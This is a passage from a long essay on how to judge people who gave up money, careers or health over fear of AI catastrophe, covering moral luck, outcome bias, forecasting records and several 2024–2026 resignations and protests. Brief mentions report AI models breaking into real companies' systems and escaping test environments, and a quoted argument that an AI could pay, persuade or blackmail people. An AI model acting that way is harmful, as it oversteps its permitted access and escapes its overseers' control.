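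In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), Peter Railton had already offered consequentialists a way to keep actual consequences as the standard. He distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which determines whether an act is right, from a way of deciding what to do. A consequentialist can say that the right act is the one that actually turns out best, and still advise people to decide by expected value, simple rules or habit if that gets better results. Someone who calculates the benefit of every kindness, for instance, will probably be a poor friend. On this view, Jill's prescription was wrong, but she decided well and deserves no blame.

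Jackson thinks a moral theory should tell people what to do, and telling Jill to prescribe whichever drug will turn out best doesn't help her. But he and Railton would judge Jill herself in much the same way. Likewise, neither has a reason to blame a donor who pays for AI safety research that, through no fault of hers, ends up making AI more dangerous. Railton's distinction allows a consequentialist to say that she did the wrong thing, while Jackson would say that she did the right thing and it turned out badly.

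Expected value isn't easy to use either. Some utilitarians adopt it because nobody can know all the actual consequences of an act, but the philosopher Fred Feldman doubts that it solves this problem. To calculate it, Jill would have to list every possible treatment and every possible result, with a probability and a value for each, which may be harder than guessing which treatment will work best. The donor is in a much worse position than Jill, because she cannot tell whether her gift has a 51% or a 49% chance of helping. Critics can't fairly expect an exact calculation from her, but they can ask whether she thought about the main ways her gift could backfire and looked for evidence she could easily have found. If a laboratory down the corridor could have identified the cure in an hour, Jill would have made a poor decision by prescribing A without asking.

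A judge also has to decide whose probabilities to use. If Jill had been certain, on a hunch, that B was the cure, B would have had the highest expected value by her own estimate. Her decision would follow from her belief, but the belief would be at fault. The same is true of someone who gives away his savings because he is certain that AI will kill everyone within two years. He may reason well from that belief, but the evidence doesn't justify his certainty.

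Jackson used his theory to answer the complaint that consequentialism tells people to neglect their families. He argued that people can usually predict how to help those they know far better than how to help strangers, so they often do the most good by helping people close to them. This counts against neglecting one's children for a speculative effort to save the world, but not decisively, because the number of strangers may be large enough to make up for the uncertainty.

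### Moral luck

Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams each presented a paper called *Moral Luck* in 1976. Nagel begins with a principle most people accept, that nobody deserves blame for what they couldn't control, and points out how rarely people apply it. If two drivers are equally careless about their brakes and one of them kills a child who runs in front of his car, he will blame himself far more than the other driver will. The law also punishes murder more severely than attempted murder, even if the attempt failed only because a bird flew into the path of the bullet.

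Luck also affects the choices people face. Nagel imagines a German who would have become an officer in a concentration camp if he hadn't left for Argentina before the Nazis came to power. Someone who joined OpenAI in its early years later had to decide whether to stay, object or resign. A schoolteacher with the same fears and character never faced that choice, so nobody will praise or condemn her for it.

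Nagel also applies this to political gambles. If the American Revolution had ended in slaughter and worse oppression, he writes, Jefferson, Franklin and Washington would still have made a noble attempt, but they would have had to blame themselves for what they had brought on their countrymen. He is describing how people judge, and he thinks the conflict between these judgements and the principle of control has no neat solution.

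In *Luck and Desert* (1986), Norvin Richards argues that luck changes what other people can find out about someone, but not what she deserves. If two drivers are equally careless and one kills a child, everyone sees how careless he was, while the other driver's carelessness remains hidden. This explanation works well for the drivers, but it is less help with a person who publishes her reasons in advance, because the result then reveals little new about her.

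Williams's example is a painter he calls Gauguin, loosely based on the real one, who leaves his family without support and goes to Tahiti to paint. Gauguin can't know beforehand that he will become a great artist, and he can't justify himself by saying that he probably will. Williams argues that only success could justify his choice, and that even success might justify it only to Gauguin himself, since his family would still have good reason to complain.

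Some kinds of failure would not count against Gauguin. If he had injured his hand on the voyage and never painted again, nobody would have learned whether he was right about his talent. He would be unjustified only if he got the chance to paint and painted badly.

Gauguin is the closest parallel in philosophy to someone who risks a great deal on an unproven belief about AI, but the comparison fails in important ways. Gauguin would know if he had succeeded because the paintings would exist, whereas nobody may ever know that a researcher helped prevent a catastrophe.

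Gauguin's plan also makes sense only if he turns out to be a great painter, while precautions can be sensible even if there was never any danger. Homeowners who repair old wiring don't expect a fire. A researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% doesn't expect one either, so she has not failed, in Williams's sense, if none comes.

The other difference is that Gauguin's family gain nothing from his art, whereas someone who acts to prevent extinction can claim to be acting partly for the people she hurts. That gives her a better excuse than Gauguin has. It also gives those people a stronger claim to hear her reasons, since she is deciding on their behalf.

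Williams's account fits the founder of a frontier laboratory better than it fits the researcher. A founder who says he can build dangerous technology more safely than his rivals is betting on his own ability, as Gauguin did. If his company causes the disaster it was meant to prevent, he can hardly defend himself by saying he had a reasonable chance of being able to build the technology safely.

### Outcome bias

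People show outcome bias when they rate a decision by its result even though they know everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, chest pain had forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it killed 8% of patients. His doctor decided to operate.

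The students rated the doctor's decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded, but rated the same decision −0.05 when the man died. Across seven such pairs, they rated the decision 0.70 higher on average when it turned out well. This may understate the effect, because many students remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Baron and Hershey later asked eight of the students whether the outcome should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven had also rated the successful decisions higher.

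The students might have suspected that the doctor knew something they didn't. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with gambles, in which 40 people could assume that a fair roulette wheel decided the result. A man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the guaranteed $200 instead, they rated that choice 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

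Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation scenario with 692 people online. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could compare a success with a failure. The doctor's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a larger gap than in the original. When the patient had made the decision himself, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90. The experiment used a single medical story, so it can't show how large the effect is elsewhere. Everyone knew the result when rating the decision, so it also can't show whether success raises people's opinion or failure lowers it.

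Aiyer and colleagues also found that most participants did not regard this as a mistake. When asked whether the outcome should count, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), every group averaged above 4. Only 44 people chose 1 or 2, and even they rated decisions higher when they succeeded. The students in 1988 had mostly said outcomes should not count, so the two studies found different views of how people ought to judge. Majority opinion can't settle whether the outcome should count. The argument against counting it is that everyone already knew the operation killed 8% of patients, and one patient's death doesn't change that figure.

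Lewis and Simmons (2020), in *Prospective Outcome Bias*, describe outcome bias as pervasive and argue that it also affects people before they act. They found that people work harder to improve their chances when those chances are already good. Raising a chance of success from 5% to 10% is worth as much as raising it from 90% to 95%, but the effort will still usually end in failure. If this carries over to AI, people who think humanity's prospects are poor may give up on work that is just as valuable as it would be if the prospects were good.

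Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome can sometimes be legitimate evidence of what the decision-maker knew. After a space shuttle accident, it is reasonable to suspect that someone ignored a warning, and to hold an inquiry. If an employee leaves a laboratory hinting at dangers he can't discuss, and an accident of that kind follows, outsiders should become more confident that he had good grounds. Some people have changed their minds about OpenAI's board as more news came out. That is sensible if the news shows what the directors knew in November 2023, but not if it only shows how the company did afterwards.

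Some evidence suggests that people can reduce the bias. Aiyer and colleagues cite work by Sezer and others in which people were less swayed by outcomes if they first had to consider the decision-maker's intentions. People judging someone who acted on a fear of AI would, by the same approach, read the reasons she gave at the time before asking how things turned out.

### Why results are a poor test here

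The better a precaution works, the more unnecessary it looks afterwards. People call this the preparedness paradox, and the usual example is the Y2K bug. Many old computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent years repairing them, and the Department of Commerce estimated the cost at roughly $100 billion in the United States alone. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the warnings had been a false alarm.

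The Y2K bug did cause some failures. A computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. Critics of the repair effort, such as the economist John Quiggin, reply that countries and small businesses that made few repairs also had few serious problems. Defenders say these places depended less on old computers or used software that others had already fixed. Most likely, the repairs prevented a great deal of trouble and some of the money was wasted.

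People can at least have that argument about Y2K, because some organisations made repairs and others didn't. Programmers could also set the clock forward on a test machine and watch the program fail. With advanced AI, there is only one world to observe, and nobody can test in advance what would happen without precautions.

The paradox is also convenient for anyone whose prediction fails, because he can always claim that his warning prevented the disaster. To make that claim credible, he needs evidence that the danger existed and a plausible account of how his warning removed it, and the absence of a disaster provides neither.

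If AI causes human extinction, nobody will be left to judge that the believers were right. Their worst prediction can therefore only look wrong or unproven to people judging by results. A smaller disaster that left survivors could still vindicate them.

Quiet years still count for something. Imagine someone who can't decide between two views, one that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another that the chance is 0.1%. She gives each view a probability of 50%. Three years then pass without a catastrophe. The chance of this was 0.9³, or 0.729, on the first view and 0.999³, or 0.997, on the second. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the 10% view is now

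0.729 / (0.729 + 0.997) ≈ 0.42.

Her estimate has fallen from 50% to about 42%. It would take 29 years without a catastrophe to bring it below 5%. If she had survived a single catastrophe in the first year, it would have risen to 99%.

Extinction complicates this calculation, because people can only ever observe years in which it hasn't happened. The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad suggests that survival is still evidence about the risk, though some people conclude that it is not. If fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and he finds himself alive, he has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could never have observed his own death.

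The update also assumes that AI was dangerous throughout the three years. Most believers think the danger begins only when AI reaches a much higher level of capability. If nobody had built such a system yet, three quiet years were almost certain on both views, and she should stay at about 50%. If she sees a one in five chance that AI was already above that level for the whole period, the chance of three quiet years on the 10% view is 0.2 × 0.729 + 0.8 × 1, or about 0.95, and she should move only to about 49%.

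This is a reasonable answer to critics who cite the years since the first warnings as proof that the fear is baseless. It becomes an evasion if believers always place the dangerous level just above the best existing system. They can avoid this by saying in advance what they expect to happen before AI reaches that level, and when.

### The forecasting record

Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, published such a forecast with several colleagues in April 2025. Their scenario, *AI 2027*, describes AI taking over the programming at a leading company in 2027 and becoming superintelligent within months. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed. Every added detail makes a scenario less likely to come true as a whole, but it also gives people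 more to check. The scenario's overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when they began writing.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the measures with numbers had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, though other ways of averaging the same predictions gave 75% or 84%. The scenario predicted that a leading AI would score 85% on a standard programming test by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly ahead of the $18 billion predicted.

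In a second grading later in 2026, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90%. It had dropped some older predictions, including the programming scores for mid-2025, so part of the improvement may come from changing the questions. The team acknowledged clear misses. A survey it had chosen to measure public concern about AI showed no rise, and China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort as the scenario described.

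In November the team decided it had become too cautious. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) calculates that this would put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. Even with its most aggressive settings, the team's own model, less than three months old, had put the chance of so large an effect below 4%. All the team's forecasters now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

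That is a large revision to base mainly on one report, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, shares the team's worries but puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to the whole method. He argues that OpenAI's and Google's records of their own work show AI completing much shorter tasks than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's tests would suggest, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, the team may be grading itself partly on tests that overstate what AI can do.

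Kokotajlo also made an earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he wrote in 2021 about the next five years. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander praises it as almost entirely right, with exceptions such as a wave of AI propaganda that didn't appear and American limits on chip exports that came in 2022 instead of the predicted 2024. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge, but anyone can check the 2021 text.

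Sceptics have done worse on the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* revisits the 2022 tournament, which compared superforecasters' and experts' forecasts of extinction risk. By 2025 the institute could check 38 of the 172 questions. Four of these were about how well AI would do on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading long texts (QuALITY), and when it would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These are the probabilities each group gave to what actually happened.

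| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters, who were less worried about extinction, underestimated it more. Four questions are a small sample, though. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

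In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) reaches a similar verdict on the past 18 months. He co-founded a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement and takes fast AI progress seriously, but he underestimated it too. He expected AI to score 32% on a set of very hard mathematics problems by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Sceptics were more accurate about the economy. Todd notes that most forecasters, including him, expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

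Many of the enthusiasts' predictions have failed too. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and an offer to bet up to $100,000 on human-level AI by the end of that year. Few people remember such claims for long, which is a good reason to prefer forecasters who publish and grade their own predictions.

A good record of predicting AI progress supports only part of the case for catastrophe. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* commented that the team could grade its predictions about test scores and revenue, but not its claims about whether AI systems really share their makers' aims. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that even two forecasters who expect the same test scores can disagree by years about when AI will match people, because only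 one of them thinks the tests measure what matters.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, people who were more accurate on the 38 questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction. A sceptic who badly underestimated AI's ability in mathematics should therefore reconsider how fast AI is improving, but his mistake doesn't show that his estimate of the risk was too low by any particular amount.

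In another study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. The answer to one of the best questions they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point.

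The institute will check its next batch of tournament questions in 2030, which will be too late to help anyone decide what to do if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that human-level AI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

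## What has been achieved by those who gave up money, careers or health?

Nobody can yet say whether anyone who gave up money, a career or their health over AI has made a catastrophe less likely. Smaller results are easier to check, such as whether a company changed its contracts or a chief executive answered a protester. Judged by those results, the clearest success so far came from a man who ended up losing no money. A protester who starved himself for a month got no reply.

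### Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google

Hinton resigned from Google in May 2023, aged 75, so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He and two students had sold Google their start-up for $44 million ten years earlier, and he was close to retirement, so leaving cost him little money. He mainly risked his standing among colleagues who thought such fears were science fiction. He told The New York Times that he had once believed general AI was decades away but now expected it sooner (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). He wanted researchers to stop scaling up their systems until they understood whether they could control them.

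The leading companies didn't stop, and have since built far more capable systems. His resignation did let him speak as a critic with no employer to protect. Four weeks later he signed the Statement on AI Risk, but he could probably have done that while still at Google, since the laboratory heads who signed it kept their jobs. Lichtenberg adds that most people in 2023 were simply astonished by AI, so there was no public backlash for his warning to build on.

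### Daniel Kokotajlo refuses to sign

Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, joined OpenAI's governance team in 2022. He resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his equity was worth about $2 million, most of his family's wealth.

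He said so publicly, and in May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported the terms. Within about a week OpenAI promised not to take back anyone's vested equity, dropped the clause from its exit papers and released most former employees from it. Kokotajlo kept his shares, but his decision was still brave, because when he refused he had good reason to think he would lose them.

The link between his refusal and the company's change of policy is easy to trace. Piper and the former employees who gave her documents deserve some of the credit. The story also drew more attention because two of OpenAI's best-known researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned the same week. But the agreement barred people from revealing that it existed, so only someone who had refused it could safely talk about it. OpenAI also gave up little, since it lost only a clause that embarrassed it and could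 carry on building the same models.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. They argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, let employees report concerns anonymously, support open criticism, and not punish people who go public after other routes have failed.

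In 2025 California passed a law that protects some employees of frontier laboratories who report catastrophic risks. This is close to part of what the letter's signatories wanted, but legislators also heard other witnesses and had other reasons to pass the law, so nobody can say how much the letter contributed.

### The hunger strikes

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, an activist now affiliated with the protest group Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He wanted Dario Amodei to meet him, acknowledge the existential risk from AI and call for an end to its development. According to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, he ended the strike after 30 days without a response because his "body was beginning to shut down".

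Amodei had already acknowledged the risk by signing the 2023 statement, and he could have granted a meeting in an afternoon. The remaining demand would have required him to disown his company's main activity. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet, who held shorter hunger strikes outside Google DeepMind's London office that month, had a more modest aim. Trazzi asked the company's head, Demis Hassabis, to say that he would stop developing frontier models if the other big companies agreed to stop too. The promise would not have bound Google DeepMind unless its rivals agreed, but the strikes ended without it.

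A hunger strike puts pressure on a company mainly through public sympathy, and few people followed Reichstadter's. He made some headlines, but Stop AI remained small. When the group later invited the press to an event on the steps of San Francisco's City Hall, only Gazetteer SF came.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon* reports that he moved to Anthropic in May 2026, believing it was more open about safety, and that he raised his concerns with his managers before leaving.

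He resigned on 8 September, after four months. Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before any of their shares vest, so he left with none, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. Anthropic went public in November, and most of his former colleagues became multimillionaires, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026).

He wrote in his post on X that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He said many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood the danger but raced ahead because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. According to the Turkish version of the post in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he wanted American laboratories to agree on the pace of development and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He also urged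 other researchers to use the moment to call for different conditions.

The post received more than 150 million views within two days. Leike's 2024 resignation post, which made a similar complaint about OpenAI, had reached 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma warned that "the world is in peril" when he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, and his announcement received about a million views in its first 48 hours.

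### What his resignation changed

The most direct effect of Coxon's public resignation was that people still at Anthropic spoke up in response. Hubinger replied to Coxon's post with his own estimate of the risk, and added that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

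Politicians also reacted quickly, with dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, calling for action within three days. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI, which insiders thought had a decent chance of being created. But Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, found little urgency among the Republican leaders who controlled both chambers. The House was due to sit for only four more days before the November elections, and the one AI-related bill its Speaker planned to bring forward was about data centres. A senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

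The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the post with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. The article appeared four days after the post, and the timing alone can't show that the senators wouldn't have united without the post. The companies' decisions to pause some training had other causes, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already taken such steps before Coxon resigned, after their models broke into real companies' systems.

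In October Coxon testified before New York's city council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin, who was promoting several bills, including one that would give whistleblowers a share of any fines. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to appear after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. The companies came because of Menin's legal powers, not because of the fame that got Coxon invited. Coxon told the council that a "kill switch" might help for a while but that the world needed a slowdown, which no city can bring about alone.

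Kokotajlo had risked a fortune and Reichstadter his health, but neither reached an audience as large as Coxon's, so Coxon's sacrifice doesn't explain why so many people listened to him. He attributed it to timing, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, because AI systems had recently been escaping from their test environments. Lichtenberg adds that Americans had turned against data centres that spring, so they were more ready to believe the worst of AI companies.

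Lichtenberg also offers a less flattering explanation, which the economist Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and they repeat it, so others hear it more often. This can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the 150 million views are no reason to think Coxon more likely to be right than Sharma, who issued much the same warning seven months earlier.

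### Why sacrifice persuades

Anyone can claim to believe something, so listeners look for signs that a speaker means it. The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that such a sign is informative only if it is harder for a pretender to give than for an honest person. Coxon's resignation fits this well. Someone who really expects AI to kill everyone within a few years has less use for shares that will make him rich, so giving them up is easier for him than for someone only pretending to be afraid.

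The anthropologist Joseph Henrich applied a similar idea to how beliefs spread, in a 2009 paper on what he called credibility-enhancing displays. A man might tell his neighbours that a blue mushroom is safe to eat. They can't see whether he believes it, but if he eats one himself, they have much better reason to think he does. Henrich argued that people evolved to pay attention to such acts because doing so protects learners from manipulation.

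In *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* (2018), Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues studied a campaign in 58 American towns in which volunteers encouraged their neighbours to install solar panels. Volunteers who had installed panels through the campaign themselves recruited 62.8% more households than those who hadn't. Keener volunteers may have been both more likely to buy panels and better at recruiting. But volunteers who had installed panels were also more persuasive in follow-up experiments, which randomly assigned people to read about one kind of volunteer or the other. Installing panels made the volunteers more persuasive by convincing people that they really believed in solar panels.

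A sacrifice can be evidence of sincerity. Suppose an onlooker thinks a researcher who warns of extinction is equally likely to be sincere or posing. Suppose also that one in five sincere researchers would give up valuable shares to make the warning, but only one in a hundred posers would. If the researcher gives up his shares, the onlooker should be about 95% confident that he is sincere (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.01)).

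It proves much less about AI. Suppose the onlooker gives the danger a 10% chance of being real. He thinks there is a 60% chance of finding sincere alarm inside the laboratories if it is real, and a 50% chance if it isn't, because worried people tend to join such places and persuade one another. Learning that the alarm is sincere should then raise his estimate only to

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 12%.

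People have died for religions that contradict one another, so at least some of them died for something false. Hunger strikers can be equally mistaken. A sacrifice does rule out one reason for ignoring a warning, which is that the speaker is making it up for money, but listeners still have to examine the argument.

### What the critics say

Elon Musk called the alarm over Coxon's post a "psy op" in a reply to the researcher Parker Thayer, whose evidence appears in Ough (2026), *Welcome to the AI doom wars*. Thayer found that accounts belonging to people worried about extinction had spread the post in its first few minutes. He linked them to funding networks backed by Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, both investors in Anthropic. Other critics suspect that frontier laboratories welcome public fear because it excites investors and leads to regulations that smaller rivals can't afford to comply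 with.

Thayer's evidence helps explain how the post spread, but it doesn't show that anyone paid Coxon or told him what to write. Thayer's theory also fits badly with the investors' interests, since he thought the aim was to regulate AI "into oblivion", which would make their Anthropic shares worthless. Musk owns a competing AI company, so he isn't a disinterested judge either.

Coxon had no Anthropic shares to profit from, and he suggested a halt that would hurt both of his former employers. It is more reasonable to suspect a financial motive in people who stayed. Axios notes that many people took Hubinger's reply for either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing" before Anthropic's share sale. The sale went ahead in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Investors evidently weren't frightened off, but this doesn't show that the warnings attracted them, and telling investors that the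 company has no plan for controlling its future products would be an unusual way to sell shares.

Gizmodo comes close to accusing Coxon of seeking attention. It points out that he gave The Wall Street Journal an exclusive before posting, went straight into interviews and now has more career options than before. All of this is true, and the calculation above leaves it out. Someone who gives up shares may want fame more than money, but anyone who wanted a warning to be heard would also have gone to a newspaper first. Coxon has since done little to protect his image. In November he told an audience at Stanford that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave.

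The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News observed that he had revealed no wrongdoing at either company. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, agrees that he should have given specific examples, though she thinks his message valuable and admires him for giving up the shares. The critics have a point, because Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared what the pressure to race would lead to. Hubinger and Marks confirmed that people in the industry hold the beliefs he reported, but those beliefs give a regulator very little to investigate.

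The charge of profiting first and warning later applies most obviously to Hinton, who worked at Google for ten years before he spoke out. His defence is that he changed his mind. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away isn't hiding anything by working on it. The charge is harder to answer for people who were already afraid while they earned their shares.

Rob Reich, a political scientist, asked Coxon at Stanford why he didn't give up his shares in OpenAI. Coxon answered, "I like money, bro," and agreed that it was "blood money", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. A few days later, after widespread mockery, he promised to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports the promise but says he hasn't named the recipients.

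Coxon made the pledge under pressure, so it is weaker evidence of his convictions than his decision to leave Anthropic. Reich was right that the shares mattered to Coxon's credibility. Shahzeen Attari and colleagues found in 2016 that people were less inclined to follow a climate researcher's advice about saving energy if they learned he used a lot at home. But Coxon's shares have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, just as the researcher's energy use had no bearing on whether his advice was good.

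### Leaving or staying

Critics also complain that people who resign leave the work to someone less careful. Anthropic's employees often use this argument to defend their own jobs, and Coxon takes it seriously. He said at Stanford that he had "not been convinced" he wouldn't have more impact by staying to do safety research, and he didn't rule out going back.

The strength of the argument depends on the person's job. Coxon worked on pre-training, which makes models more capable. If Anthropic, a company of about 5,300 people, replaced him with someone equally good, his departure changed almost nothing there. Otherwise, it slightly slowed the work he feared. A safety researcher has more reason to worry about who will take over, but may be able to continue the work elsewhere, as Leike did when he joined Anthropic soon after resigning from OpenAI.

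Before resigning, Coxon considered moving to a safety role but decided that even this "felt like being complicit in the race". His reason concerned his own part in the project, and it would hold even if staying did more good. A consequentialist would reject it, but many other people would accept it, as they accept that a doctor may refuse to take part in an execution even if a less skilled doctor will replace her.

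Hubinger agrees with Coxon about the danger but remains at Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, sees both men as caught in the same trap, since everyone thinks that stopping alone would hand the lead to whoever worries least. Outsiders find it harder to judge the sincerity of those who stay, because staying pays extremely well. The money can do good. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the sale price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. But an employee whose fortune depends on the company has a strong motive to conclude that working there makes the world safer, and may not notice that motive's influence.

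Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wants AI company employees to object loudly from inside and sometimes to resign publicly. His *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* argues that this works partly because the companies depend on scarce staff and fear losing them if the companies look like the villains. On this view, employees who stay have influence because they might leave, and managers will take that possibility seriously only if some employees do leave.

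Objecting from inside can also end badly. Wiblin describes how OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in simultaneous meetings. He thinks the reasons they say they were given were weak. OpenAI later cited a larger breach of trust but didn't say exactly what it was. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said at the New York hearing that she had not been involved in the decision and that the company protects employees who report safety concerns. Without knowing what the three did, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished them for raising the alarm or for breaking a reasonable rule. Other employees may become more cautious either way.

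In September 2026 Coxon, who quit Anthropic, and Hubinger, who stayed, each made the other more effective. Without Hubinger, people could have dismissed Coxon as a junior employee who had been there for four months. Hubinger was harder to dismiss because he ran the research that was supposed to solve the problem, and he would have lost that authority if he had resigned years earlier. But his long-held views had caused no public alarm, and millions of people learned of them only after Coxon quit.

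## Does the belief harm those who hold it, and would that count against it?

Coxon and Kokotajlo chose what to give up. Some critics think fear of AI also makes people lose things they never agreed to give up, such as their peace of mind, their friends outside the movement or their good judgement. If so, that is a reason to worry about the believers. Critics often treat it as a reason to reject the belief too, which is a separate claim.

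### Two ways to judge a strange belief

*Superintelligence* (2016), a conference talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski published on Idle Words, is the best-known case of this kind. He imagines visitors in robes who announce that a UFO will reach Earth in two years and that humanity must prepare. Someone who takes what he calls the inside view examines their arguments, while someone who takes the outside view notices the robes, the remote compound and the way they speak in unison, and concludes that they belong to a cult even if she can't refute anything they say.

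Cegłowski makes both inside and outside arguments against the fear of AI. His inside arguments question whether a very intelligent machine would be powerful or want power. He argues that Stephen Hawking couldn't talk a cat into a carrier, so a machine that can only talk might be just as helpless with people. He also says the smartest person he ever met spent his days playing World of Warcraft, so intelligence doesn't guarantee ambition. Finally, he argues that brains are too interconnected for anyone to repeatedly improve one part, and that AI may be the same.

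*Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answers him point by point. It argues that a program with an internet connection could hire somebody to catch the cat, and that people are easier to persuade, pay or blackmail than cats. Companies have little reason to build an AI as idle as Cegłowski's friend, though such an AI is possible. A program, unlike a brain surgeon, can rewrite its own code and restart. These are ordinary disagreements about AI that evidence can help settle.

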